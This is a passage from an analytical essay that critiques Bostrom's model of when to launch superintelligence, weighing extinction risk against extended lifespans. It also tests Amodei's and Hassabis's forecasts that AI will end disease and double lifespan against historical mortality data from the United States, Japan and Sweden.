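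If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, the two options break even when

(1 − x) × 1,400 = 40

x = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The paper's general formula also allows life to get better as well as longer. With m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after launch, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of life, the cutoff is

x = 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The cutoff rises to 98.6% if life after launch is twice as good, and to 99.7% if ten times as good. When the cutoff is this close to 100%, the exact assumptions hardly matter. Even if the medicine gave people 700 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would still be 94%.

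Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative. Most deaths in the early twenties have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too. Even so, an 80-year-old American's yearly risk of death would have to fall from 4.6% to 0.07%, a cut of more than 98%, and never rise again. Stopping the rise in risk at age 70 would give people only about 55 more years, so most of the 1,400 years depends on rejuvenation, for which the evidence is still limited.

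### The cautious case of 20 extra years

Bostrom also works out the cutoff for a gain of only 20 years, which might apply if medicine left the aging process itself alone. People would then have 60 years left instead of 40:

x = 1 − 40/60 = 33.3%

If life also became twice as good, the cutoff would be 66.7%.

The 20-year gain in the cautious case is large by the standards of an actual life table, though Bostrom describes his assumptions about life extension as "very modest". A 40-year-old American can expect to live another 41 years, and halving every death rate from then on would add 7. Adding 20 would require cutting death rates by more than 80% at every age. About the same gain would come from making everyone 20 years old again, once, and letting them age normally afterwards, since a 20-year-old American can expect to live another 60 years.

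### Waiting for a safer launch

Most of the paper is about when to launch. In the timing version, 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year before launch and 1 in 1,400 afterwards. The chance that a launch would kill everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. If the launch happens after t years, expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

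The first term is the number of years people live while they wait for the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The rate of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 when research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

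p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

At 10% progress a year, p* is 18.6%. Suppose the risk is now 20%. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. It also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but this matters only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so the loss is also two percentage points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk were one in six, people would do best to launch immediately.

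The best wait before launching advanced AI is shorter when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. At 90% a year, it is 1.7 years, because the risk falls quickly. At 1% a year, it is zero, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

### Discounting and the value of very long lives

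These results treat a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. Bostrom then makes three changes, each added to the one before. The first discounts future years at 3% a year, the second makes life after launch twice as good, and the third gives each additional year of life less value than the last. The table shows how long it is best to wait in each version:

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
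|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait | 27.1 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it removes most of the value of living for centuries. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The cutoff for launching now or never is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%, less than half the original figure. Even living forever would be worth only slightly more than living for 1,400 years, so at this rate it matters little whether medicine raises life expectancy to 1,400 years or 14,000.

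Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years with the same kind of curve that Jones applies to consumption, but with a much gentler curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. This curvature implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining years. Bostrom suggests that few people would accept a 50% chance of death for the same gain, and many would presumably refuse 40% as well. Accounting for diminishing value alone lowers the 97% cutoff only to about 93%.

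A launch can still be dangerous after a long wait. With all three changes and safety progress of 10% a year, people who start at a risk of 50%, 80% or 95% should wait between 8 and 14 years, and then launch with about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. They would get the risk down to about 4% before launching only if research cut it by 50% a year.

### The death rate while people wait

A constant death rate of 2.5% gives people the right average number of years left, but it makes far too many of them die early. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In the model, 22% of people die within ten years, compared with the roughly 8% of people alive today who actually will.

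This makes no difference to the 97% and 33% cutoffs, which depend only on averages. It makes a large difference to the timing results, because the death rate is the cost of waiting. The formula for p* works for any current death rate, so it is easy to see what happens with more realistic ones. These figures assume that safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and leave out discounting:

| Who is waiting | Yearly death rate | Launching now is best if the risk is below |
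|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 18.6% |
| Everyone, at the actual world rate | 0.75% | 6% |
| An American aged 80 | 4.6% | 30% |
| An American aged 60 | 0.88% | 7% |
| An American aged 40 | 0.22% | 1.4% |

With a starting risk of 20%, replacing the 2.5% death rate with the actual world rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less after accounting for the rise in death rates as the group ages. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that everyone would have after launch, so waiting another year adds no risk for them, although that changes as they get older.

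Bostrom recognizes that old and sick people have reason to want an earlier launch than the young, but the tables use one death rate for everyone. Americans don't reach a 2.5% yearly risk of death until about age 73. The paper's short waits therefore roughly suit a person in their seventies and are too short for the population as a whole.

### If death rates fall before launch

The paper considers what would happen if death rates changed shortly before launch. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, since "many medical innovations must pass through extensive clinical trials" and then take more time to reach people around the world. If anything, he expects any sudden change at that stage to be an increase, perhaps because AI has helped someone make biological weapons or contributed to a major war.

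This caution doesn't carry over to the main model, where the death rate drops from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400 on the day of the launch. Even if superintelligence designed better drugs and ran better trials than earlier systems, doctors would have to find out whether a treatment keeps people alive, which takes years with current methods, and factories and clinics would have to supply it to eight billion people. The paper gives no reason to think all of this would happen at once. A delay of ten or twenty years would hardly change the 97% cutoff, because 1,400 years is so much longer, but it would lower the cutoff considerably for anyone who discounts at 3%.

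Bostrom studies earlier changes in mortality with a version of the model in which safety progress comes in stages. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can experiment on it directly. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. He recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because safety progress is fastest just after the system is ready.

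The next table gives the best length for that pause if such a system existed today. It includes all three changes from the previous section, with a 3% discount rate except in the last column:

| Starting risk | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, discounting at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
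| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

When the death rate has already fallen to 1 in 1,400 a year, launching superintelligence doesn't lengthen anyone's life. People still launch eventually in this version because the model assumes their lives will be twice as good afterwards. Without that assumption, they would have nothing to gain, and the best choice would be never to launch.

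Bostrom finds that the pause lengthens fairly little at a 3% discount rate, partly because most safety progress comes early and partly because discounting outweighs mortality. The increases are small when the risk is low, but at a risk of 50% the pause becomes almost five times as long.

Death rates wouldn't need to fall before the launch decision, as long as people could see the drop coming. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline, expected within five years. If people then waited 50 years for a safer launch, they would face five years of ordinary risk and 45 years at a tenth of it, equivalent to about nine and a half years at today's death rates.

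### Life extension without superintelligence

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, argued that it hardly examines other ways of living longer. One pointed out that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough would be without superintelligence. The main tables keep the death rate at 2.5% until launch, which in effect sets the chance of such a breakthrough at zero.

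Another commenter replied that the section on changing death rates covers this possibility. The critic answered that the section describes what a breakthrough would lead to but not how likely one is, although Bostrom says a breakthrough could delay the launch considerably.

In the comments, Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. But progress has been slow, and expensive treatments might not reach enough people to make a difference globally. AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which Bostrom considers another reason to put any pause as late as possible. Waiting also leaves people exposed to other disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

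None of these replies includes a probability, so the objection stands. How much it matters depends on the risk from AI. If death rates had already collapsed, someone who puts that risk at 5% would wait only a few weeks longer, at least with 3% discounting, but someone who puts it at 80% would wait almost 12 years longer and so should want to know how likely the breakthrough is.

### A 97% chance that everyone dies, or the death of 97% of people

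Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in the model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In response, a LessWrong reader imagined killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. This gives the same expected years of life as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies, so the launch-or-never model treats the two as equally good. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. But the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

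Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The later versions take more into account. Bostrom added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group of people differently from allowing a technology to go ahead. The killing would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some would consider bad in itself, even if everyone had faced the same odds beforehand.

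The first part of this reply fits poorly with the paper, whose tables of cutoffs are headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The reader also pointed out that the later versions have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the chance of extinction is still 32%. Jones's model shares this problem, as does any model that only adds up individual chances of survival, whatever it assumes about medicine.

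### Counting only people alive today

Some of the harshest criticism comes from *Full speed ahead!* by the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who calls Bostrom a major influence. Haggstrom finds the exclusive focus on living people in Bostrom's paper very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Haggstrom expects Bostrom to answer critics by saying that his paper only follows a moral view to its conclusions. This would be a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

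Haggstrom also objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. If asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most people would probably reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. The paper doesn't discuss consent, but Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, just as a patient normally has to consent to surgery.

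Critics on LessWrong added that the choice of moral view largely determines the answer before any calculation. They said the same reasoning implies that every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for even a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth analyzing separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. In the paper, he argues that family ties roughly cancel out, since people who want to protect their grandchildren have reason to wait and people who want to save their grandparents have reason to hurry. That argument covers only relatives who are already alive, and Haggstrom notes that it leaves out anyone who cares about later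 generations.

One reader tested how much the choice matters by rerunning the basic timing model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Across the paper's basic scenarios, every wait grew by at least four years, and none of them called for an immediate launch any more. (The same test uncovered a misprint in the paper, which gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, when the correct figure is 31.4.)

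## Amodei's forecast: AI doubles the human lifespan

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years within five to ten years of its arrival. He gives reasons for his forecast, whereas Jones and Bostrom assume longer lives to see what would follow.

### From faster discoveries to a 150-year life

Amodei's forecast covers the first five to ten years after powerful AI is developed. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but left the date open.

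Amodei thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are general tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Other advances in biology and medicine mostly follow from them.

Amodei then argues that more talent would speed up these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began with little money or attention. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Millions of copies of powerful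 AI would supply the missing talent by running whole research programs as well as analyzing data.

At ten times the speed, 50 to 100 years of biological progress would fit into five to ten years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He estimates what it would contain by asking what human scientists would have achieved in a century without AI. His answers include eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and treating heart disease much better.

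Amodei's last forecast is a doubling of the human lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 in the 20th century, so he considers it "on trend" for another century of progress to double it again. He adds that some drugs already lengthen the lives of rats and that some turtles live for 200 years. People who expect to reach 150 might live long enough for further advances to bring them to "escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends their lives faster than they age.

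### The limits Amodei accepts

Amodei expects some obstacles to remain however intelligent AI becomes. Cells and animals take time to grow, good data are scarce, and some biological systems may be too complex to predict. Laws and people's habits also slow progress. For these reasons he is very skeptical that even powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He expects clinical trials to remain too slow, but thinks treatments with large effects would pass through them much faster than most drugs do today.

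He also says that his list of medical advances is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Some rare cancers might persist, and damage from existing Alzheimer's disease might be very hard to reverse. Escape velocity may not be biologically possible.

Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the forecast's five to ten years without knowing it yet. Suppose a treatment made people age at half speed. Ten years later, those who took it would have the death rates of people five years younger, which would be about a third lower than without it. That is a large benefit, but it would arrive gradually, whereas in Jones's and Bostrom's models death rates fall to their new level on the first day.

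In the other footnote, Amodei acknowledges that slowing aging is biologically different from curing diseases. He says he is willing to rely on the statistical trend here anyway, because smooth trends usually combine many different parts and human science "would probably find a way" to continue this one. His 150-year figure therefore depends mainly on whether the trend is a good guide.

### Can the 20th century happen again?

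The first problem is that life expectancy rose by only 35 years in Amodei's example, from 40 to 75, and another rise of that size would bring it to 110. Reaching 150 requires a gain of 75 years, over twice as large. The trend leads to 150 only if life expectancy grows by a constant percentage, and the essay gives no reason to expect that. Amodei also estimates that AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress, but his forecast of a doubling relies on the full 100.

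The second problem is that much of the 20th-century gain came from saving children, as Amodei notes in passing. In a population where three in ten newborns die at an average age of two and the rest live to 56 on average, life expectancy is about 40. If those three in ten lived as long as everyone else, life expectancy would rise to 56, even though adults lived no longer than before.

Rich countries have almost no gains of this kind left. Americans who reach 20 can expect to live another 59.7 years, so if nobody died before that age, life expectancy at birth would be 79.7 years, compared with 79.0 now. The same sum works for later ages:

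| If no American died before age | Life expectancy at birth would be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 79.7 |
| 40 | 81.0 |
| 65 | 84.7 |
| 80 | 89.4 |

Preventing every death before 80 would add only about ten years to life expectancy. Adult life expectancy also rose in the 20th century and could rise further in this one, but almost all the extra years needed to reach 150 would have to come at ages hardly anyone reaches today.

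Amodei says that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, and that this puts the world on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A century at that pace would cut cancer death rates by 87%, but the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take nearly 150 years. If death rates from every cause fell by 2% a year at every age, the Gompertz formula gives a gain in life expectancy of about 11 years after 50 years and 22 after 100, which would bring American life expectancy to around 100.

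None of this rules out people living to 150. If people aged at half speed from birth, life expectancy would be close to 140 even without other improvements. But medicine has little record of slowing human aging, so the past rise in life expectancy is weak evidence that medicine will slow aging in the future, however many researchers work on the problem.

The earlier step from discoveries to death rates is also uncertain. Finding important tools ten times as fast doesn't necessarily make mortality fall ten times as fast. Amodei points out that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half, but part of that decline came from a drop in smoking, which a better laboratory technique wouldn't have caused.

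### What curing a disease would add

Demographers use cause-deleted life tables to estimate how much longer people would live without a particular disease. They remove the deaths it causes at each age, leave the risk from everything else unchanged, and recalculate how many people survive. If a disease causes a share r of deaths at every age, the new share of people alive at age x is

l(x)^(1 − r)

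where l(x) is the share alive at that age now. With r at one half, this is the square root used earlier for halved death rates.

Applying the formula to the American life table for 2024 gives the following estimates. The shares for heart disease and cancer come from the 2025 death counts, and Alzheimer's disease accounts for roughly 4% of deaths. These are illustrative calculations that treat each share as the same at all ages:

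| Disease eliminated | Share of deaths | Years added at birth | New life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 4% | 0.5 | 79.5 |
| Cancer | 20% | 2.6 | 81.6 |
| Heart disease | 22% | 2.9 | 81.9 |
| Cancer and heart disease | 43% | 6.3 | 85.3 |
| All three | 46% | 7.0 | 86.0 |

A complete cure for cancer would therefore add less than three years to the average American life. The people it saved would gain around 13 years each, but only about one American in five dies of cancer.

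People saved from cancer would gain 13 years rather than several decades, because most would already be old and could still die of any other cause. Without cancer, an 80-year-old American's yearly risk of dying would fall only from 4.6% to about 3.7%.

This also explains why curing both cancer and heart disease adds more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each alone. If both were cured, someone saved from cancer could not die of a heart attack a few years later. This extra gain is modest, though, and a gain of 75 years would still require the roughly thousandfold cut in death rates described earlier.

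Real cause-deleted tables use each disease's actual share of deaths at each age, which changes the results somewhat. For example, the gain from curing Alzheimer's would be less than half a year, because most people who die of it are in their eighties or older. These tables still usually assume that the people a cure saves are as healthy as everyone else their age. If those people are frailer, the true gain is smaller. The gain could be larger if the cure also helped against other diseases, as a drug that reduced obesity might. Life expectancy also doesn't measure the whole benefit, especially for Alzheimer's, which can take away years of good life before death.

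### What Amodei has said since the essay

Amodei repeated the lifespan forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 23, 2025. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI safety researcher announces their departure over safety concerns*, he presented it as a guess and "not a very exact science". He thought biology could make 100 years of progress in five or ten "if we really get this AI stuff right", and that "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy" for a century of progress. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he named the physical world and human bureaucracy as the main obstacles in the same discussion. AI-designed drugs would still need clinical trials and regulatory approval.

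He made the claim again on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site. Since then he has talked more about diseases than about lifespan. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he writes that "it is possible that we will greatly increase the human lifespan", but gives no number. The remark is in a list of changes that might go wrong because they happen so quickly.

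In September 2026, Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026). The Chinese site 新浪网 (2026) reports that this prediction depends on researchers being able to use AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

Amodei did not mention this condition in the video that Anthropic released in November 2026 to sell its shares to investors. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In their letter to the same investors, the founders wrote more cautiously of "potentially curing" such diseases (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Other medical critics said that the necessary trials alone would take too long (TechSpot,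 *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026).

The forecast wasn't new, though a company selling shares has a reason to describe its prospects generously. In his 2024 essay, Amodei had already imagined that the medical advances he described would arrive in seven to twelve years, between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI came soon. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 ends at about the same time. Three months before the video, Amodei had conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not delivered, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*.

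### Hassabis and the end of disease

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures, has made an even broader claim. On *60 Minutes* on April 20, 2025, he said that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or weeks, and that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases". Asked whether AI could end disease, he answered, as quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2025), "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so". The CBS News summary, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, similarly reports him saying that the end of disease "could be within reach". Headlines saying that AI would cure every disease in ten years left out the "maybe" in both of his statements.

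Hassabis doesn't seem to have withdrawn the claim or set a fixed date. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he believed simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient". Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff he founded to develop drugs with AI, was still doing preclinical tests on its cancer drugs and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year. In June, Nickson (2026), introducing *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, still described his aim as curing every disease "within the next decade". If Nickson's description is right, the target date is now about a year later than it was in the first interview.

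How much ending "all diseases" would lengthen life depends on whether aging counts as a disease. If it doesn't, people would still become frailer and more likely to die as they got older, even if doctors could no longer attribute their deaths to a familiar disease. If it does, Americans would die only from accidents, suicide and homicide, which together kill roughly 250,000 a year. That is about 0.07% of the population, the same death rate Bostrom assumes.

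Other technology executives have gone further. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that longevity was not a "particularly hard" problem, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in November that AI could eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot. Neither report includes an estimate of how far death rates would fall, or by when.

### Whether the risk models rely on these forecasts

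Bostrom's paper cites Amodei's essay, but the paper's life expectancy of 1,400 years doesn't come from the essay and is more than nine times Amodei's 150 years. Jones's working paper can't have relied on the essay, which appeared eleven months later.

Amodei's predictions about cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's could justify Jones's halved death rate, but neither those predictions nor the halved death rate would be a reason to expect a 150-year life. Amodei's forecasts could still be used to defend Jones's assumption, since both Amodei and Jones speak of doubling the length of life.

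## How fast death rates have fallen so far

American death rates have fallen by an average of 1% a year since 1900, fast enough to halve them in about 70 years. For AI to halve them in ten years, they would have to fall seven times as fast.

These figures are for the age-adjusted death rate, the rate a country would have if its mix of ages never changed. Without the adjustment, an aging country can seem to be getting less healthy even while the risk of death falls at every age. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the American rate fell from 2,684 deaths per 100,000 people in 1900 to 776 in 2024. It had halved by about 1970 and has nearly halved again since.

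If the death rate falls by a fraction r each year, the number of years it takes to halve is

t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

This gives 69 years at 1% a year and 34 years at 2%. Halving in ten years takes a fall of 6.7% a year. The actual pace has varied a great deal:

| Period | Average yearly fall, all ages | Average yearly fall, 65 and over | Years to halve the all-ages rate at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
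| 1900–1936 | 0.66% | 0.20% | 105 |
| 1936–1954 | 2.13% | 1.72% | 32 |
| 1954–1968 | 0.02% | slight rise | over 3,000 |
| 1968–1982 | 1.99% | 1.86% | 34 |
| 1982–1999 | 0.60% | 0.29% | 115 |
| 1999–2009 | 1.61% | 1.80% | 43 |
| 2009–2024 | 0.44% | 0.57% | 157 |
| 1900–2024 | 1.00% | 0.77% | 69 |

To halve death rates in ten years, AI would have to make them fall about three times as fast as in the best of these periods, and about sixteen times as fast as they have since 2009. The long-run average also overstates progress among older people, because death rates fell fastest among the young. Since 1900, they have fallen by 2.8% a year for children under 15, but by only 0.9% for people aged 65 to 84 and 0.6% for those over 85. At the average pace for everyone over 65, death rates take 90 years to halve.

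The halving of death rates in Jones's model would take about 70 years at the usual American pace. Amodei thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If the fall in death rates sped up as much, they could halve in about five to ten years.

### The fastest declines in the United States

The biggest sustained fall came between 1936 and 1954, when antibiotics arrived and living standards rose quickly. The overall death rate dropped by about a third. Among children, and among women aged 15 to 49, it fell by almost 5% a year, fast enough to halve in 14 years.

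Death rates then stopped falling for 14 years, and men's rose. The decline resumed in 1968, and by 1982 the overall rate was a quarter lower. The Social Security actuaries credit new treatments, as well as Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs that gave many old and poor people access to care. The rate fell another 15% in a third fast period, from 1999 to 2009, as drugs and surgery for heart and cancer patients improved. Two-thirds of the decline since 1900 came in these three periods, which make up a third of the years.

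Deaths from heart disease began to fall in the late 1960s, but comparable figures by cause start in 1979. Since 1979, the death rate from cardiovascular disease, which includes strokes, has fallen by about 2.1% a year, or more than 60% in total. This decline is probably the closest precedent for AI defeating a major disease. At that pace, the death rate halves in 33 years, but the decline slowed to 0.7% a year over the last decade of the period.

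Over the same 45 years, the death rate from all causes fell by much less, about 36% for men and 24% for women. One reason is that the death rate from dementia rose by about 7% a year. Part of that rise probably comes from doctors recording dementia more often, but some people who would once have died of a heart attack now live long enough to develop it.

### Japan and Sweden

Japan has had faster declines in death rates than any in the American record. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024* shows life expectancy rising by more than nine years for both sexes between 1947 and 1950–52. The share of women dying before age 40 fell from 29% to 17%. Japan was recovering from a war and could adopt sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics that already existed elsewhere. So death rates can nearly halve within a few years, at least when the treatments are ready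 and many of those dying are young.

Japan's later progress is more relevant to AI because it helped older people. In 1970, a Japanese woman who had reached 65 had a 26% chance of dying before 75. By 1990 this had halved to 13%. For men it fell from 40% to 24%. Halving everyone's risk in ten years would require progress about twice as fast as Japanese women made at these ages. Their progress later slowed, with their risk falling to 7.6% in 2010 and only to 6.9% in 2024.

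Sweden's progress has been steadier. Since 1970, life expectancy there has risen by about eight years for women, to 85.6, and by about ten years for men, to 82.5 (Ma and Dabergott 2026, *Livslängden i Sverige 2021–2025*). Halving death rates at every age adds about eight years to life expectancy, so the gain for Swedish women is equivalent to about one halving in 55 years.

### How much of the decline came from medicine

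Hopes that AI will help people live longer rest largely on new treatments, so it matters how much treatments contributed to past declines in death rates. The Social Security actuaries attribute those declines to antibiotics and immunizations, clean water and waste removal, access to primary care, medical advances such as blood pressure drugs and bypass surgery, and rising living standards. They don't estimate how much each contributed. The causes are hard to separate because they depend on each other. For example, blood pressure drugs only help people who can afford to see a doctor.

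Between 1900 and 1936, before antibiotics, the death rate of American children fell by about two-thirds. Across all ages, around a fifth of the decline since 1900 took place in those years. Immunization explains some of this early decline, but cleaner water, better food and better housing probably explain much of the rest.

The British physician Thomas McKeown argued that broad economic and social change, rather than medicine or public health measures, caused the rapid fall in mortality in industrial countries. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) write in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* that later evidence has overturned this thesis, although researchers still debate how much health depends on general living conditions and how much on specific interventions.

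Behavior has mattered too, especially in the more recent decline. Americans have smoked less since the 1960s, and the actuaries attribute much of the progress against lung cancer to this. But obesity has become more common, and the actuaries expect its effects on heart disease, diabetes and cancer to accumulate.

An AI that speeds up medical research would speed up only the part of the decline in death rates that comes from new treatments. Suppose that new treatments caused half of the average 1% yearly fall, that AI made this half ten times as fast, and that everything else continued as before. Death rates would then fall by 5.5% a year and halve in about 12 years. If treatments caused only a third of the decline, halving would take about 17 years. Both shares are illustrative, and both calculations assume that treatments reach patients as quickly as researchers discover them.

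### Covid-19 and the latest figures

The pandemic raised the American death rate by 18% between 2019 and 2021, and by 2024 the rate was only 2% below its 2019 level. Life expectancy had already stalled before the pandemic. It peaked in 2014 at just under 79 years and fell to under 76.5 in 2021, according to CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*. CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) puts the 2024 record at 79.0, barely above the 2014 peak.

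Between 2021 and 2024, the American death rate fell by almost 6% a year as the country recovered from the COVID-19 pandemic. That is close to the 6.7% a year needed to halve the rate in a decade, but it would be a mistake to see it as the start of a new trend.

In provisional figures for 2025, Ahmad and colleagues put the age-adjusted US death rate at a record low, 4.6% below the 2024 rate. But they warn that the population estimates for the two years come from different methods, and this seems to have a large effect on the result. Deaths among people aged 85 and over rose by 1% while their death rate fell by almost 8%, which would require the number of people that age to have grown by 9% in one year. The Social Security actuaries, extrapolating from deaths through May, estimated that the overall rate hardly changed in 2025.

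Other rich countries have recovered to different degrees. Sweden's age-adjusted mortality in 2025 was the lowest on record, according to Socialstyrelsen's *Statistics on Causes of Death 2025* (2026), and Swedish women's life expectancy was 0.8 years above its 2019 level. In England, male life expectancy reached 80 for the first time in 2025, according to the government's *Mortality profile* (2026). Spanish women's life expectancy, the highest in Europe, was still 0.2 years below its 2019 level in 2024. Japanese life expectancy rose in 2025 to 87.33 years for women and 81.35 for men, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025*, but both figures were lower than in 2020.

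### Is life expectancy rising more slowly?

Demographers were arguing about a slowdown long before the pandemic. The best-known case for steady progress is Oeppen and Vaupel's *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), which tracked the highest national life expectancy in the world at each date. For women, this record had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. It passed from New Zealand to Norway and then to Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*.

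Oeppen and Vaupel argued that when life expectancy seems to level off in a country, it is usually because a leading country is falling behind or a lagging one has finished catching up. They also pointed out that experts had repeatedly and wrongly announced a ceiling on life expectancy. On average, populations passed these ceilings within five years of publication, according to Our World in Data. A 1928 study put the maximum below 65 years, when life expectancy in New Zealand already exceeded that maximum.

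The main opposing case is *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), by the American demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where life expectancy was highest in 2019, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed considerably. According to the German medical magazine sportärztezeitung, they thought it likely that at most 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 unless medicine could slow aging itself. If both sexes reached those limits, about 10% of newborns would live to 100, compared with 14.5% if every American death rate were halved.

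In 1990, Olshansky and his colleagues also correctly forecast that the rise in life expectancy would start to slow at the beginning of the 21st century, as he told TIME (2024).

Japan's figures support his claim that gains in life expectancy have slowed. Japanese women have ranked first in the world for 41 years in a row, according to The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026). Their life expectancy rose by 4.1 years in the 1970s, 3.1 in the 1980s, 2.7 in the 1990s, 1.7 in the 2000s and 1.4 in the 2010s. If it had kept rising by 2.5 years a decade after 2000, it would have been almost 91 in 2025 instead of 87.3. Women in Hong Kong, which the national rankings leave out, live longer, but their life expectancy of 88.4 years in 2024 was also well below that trend.

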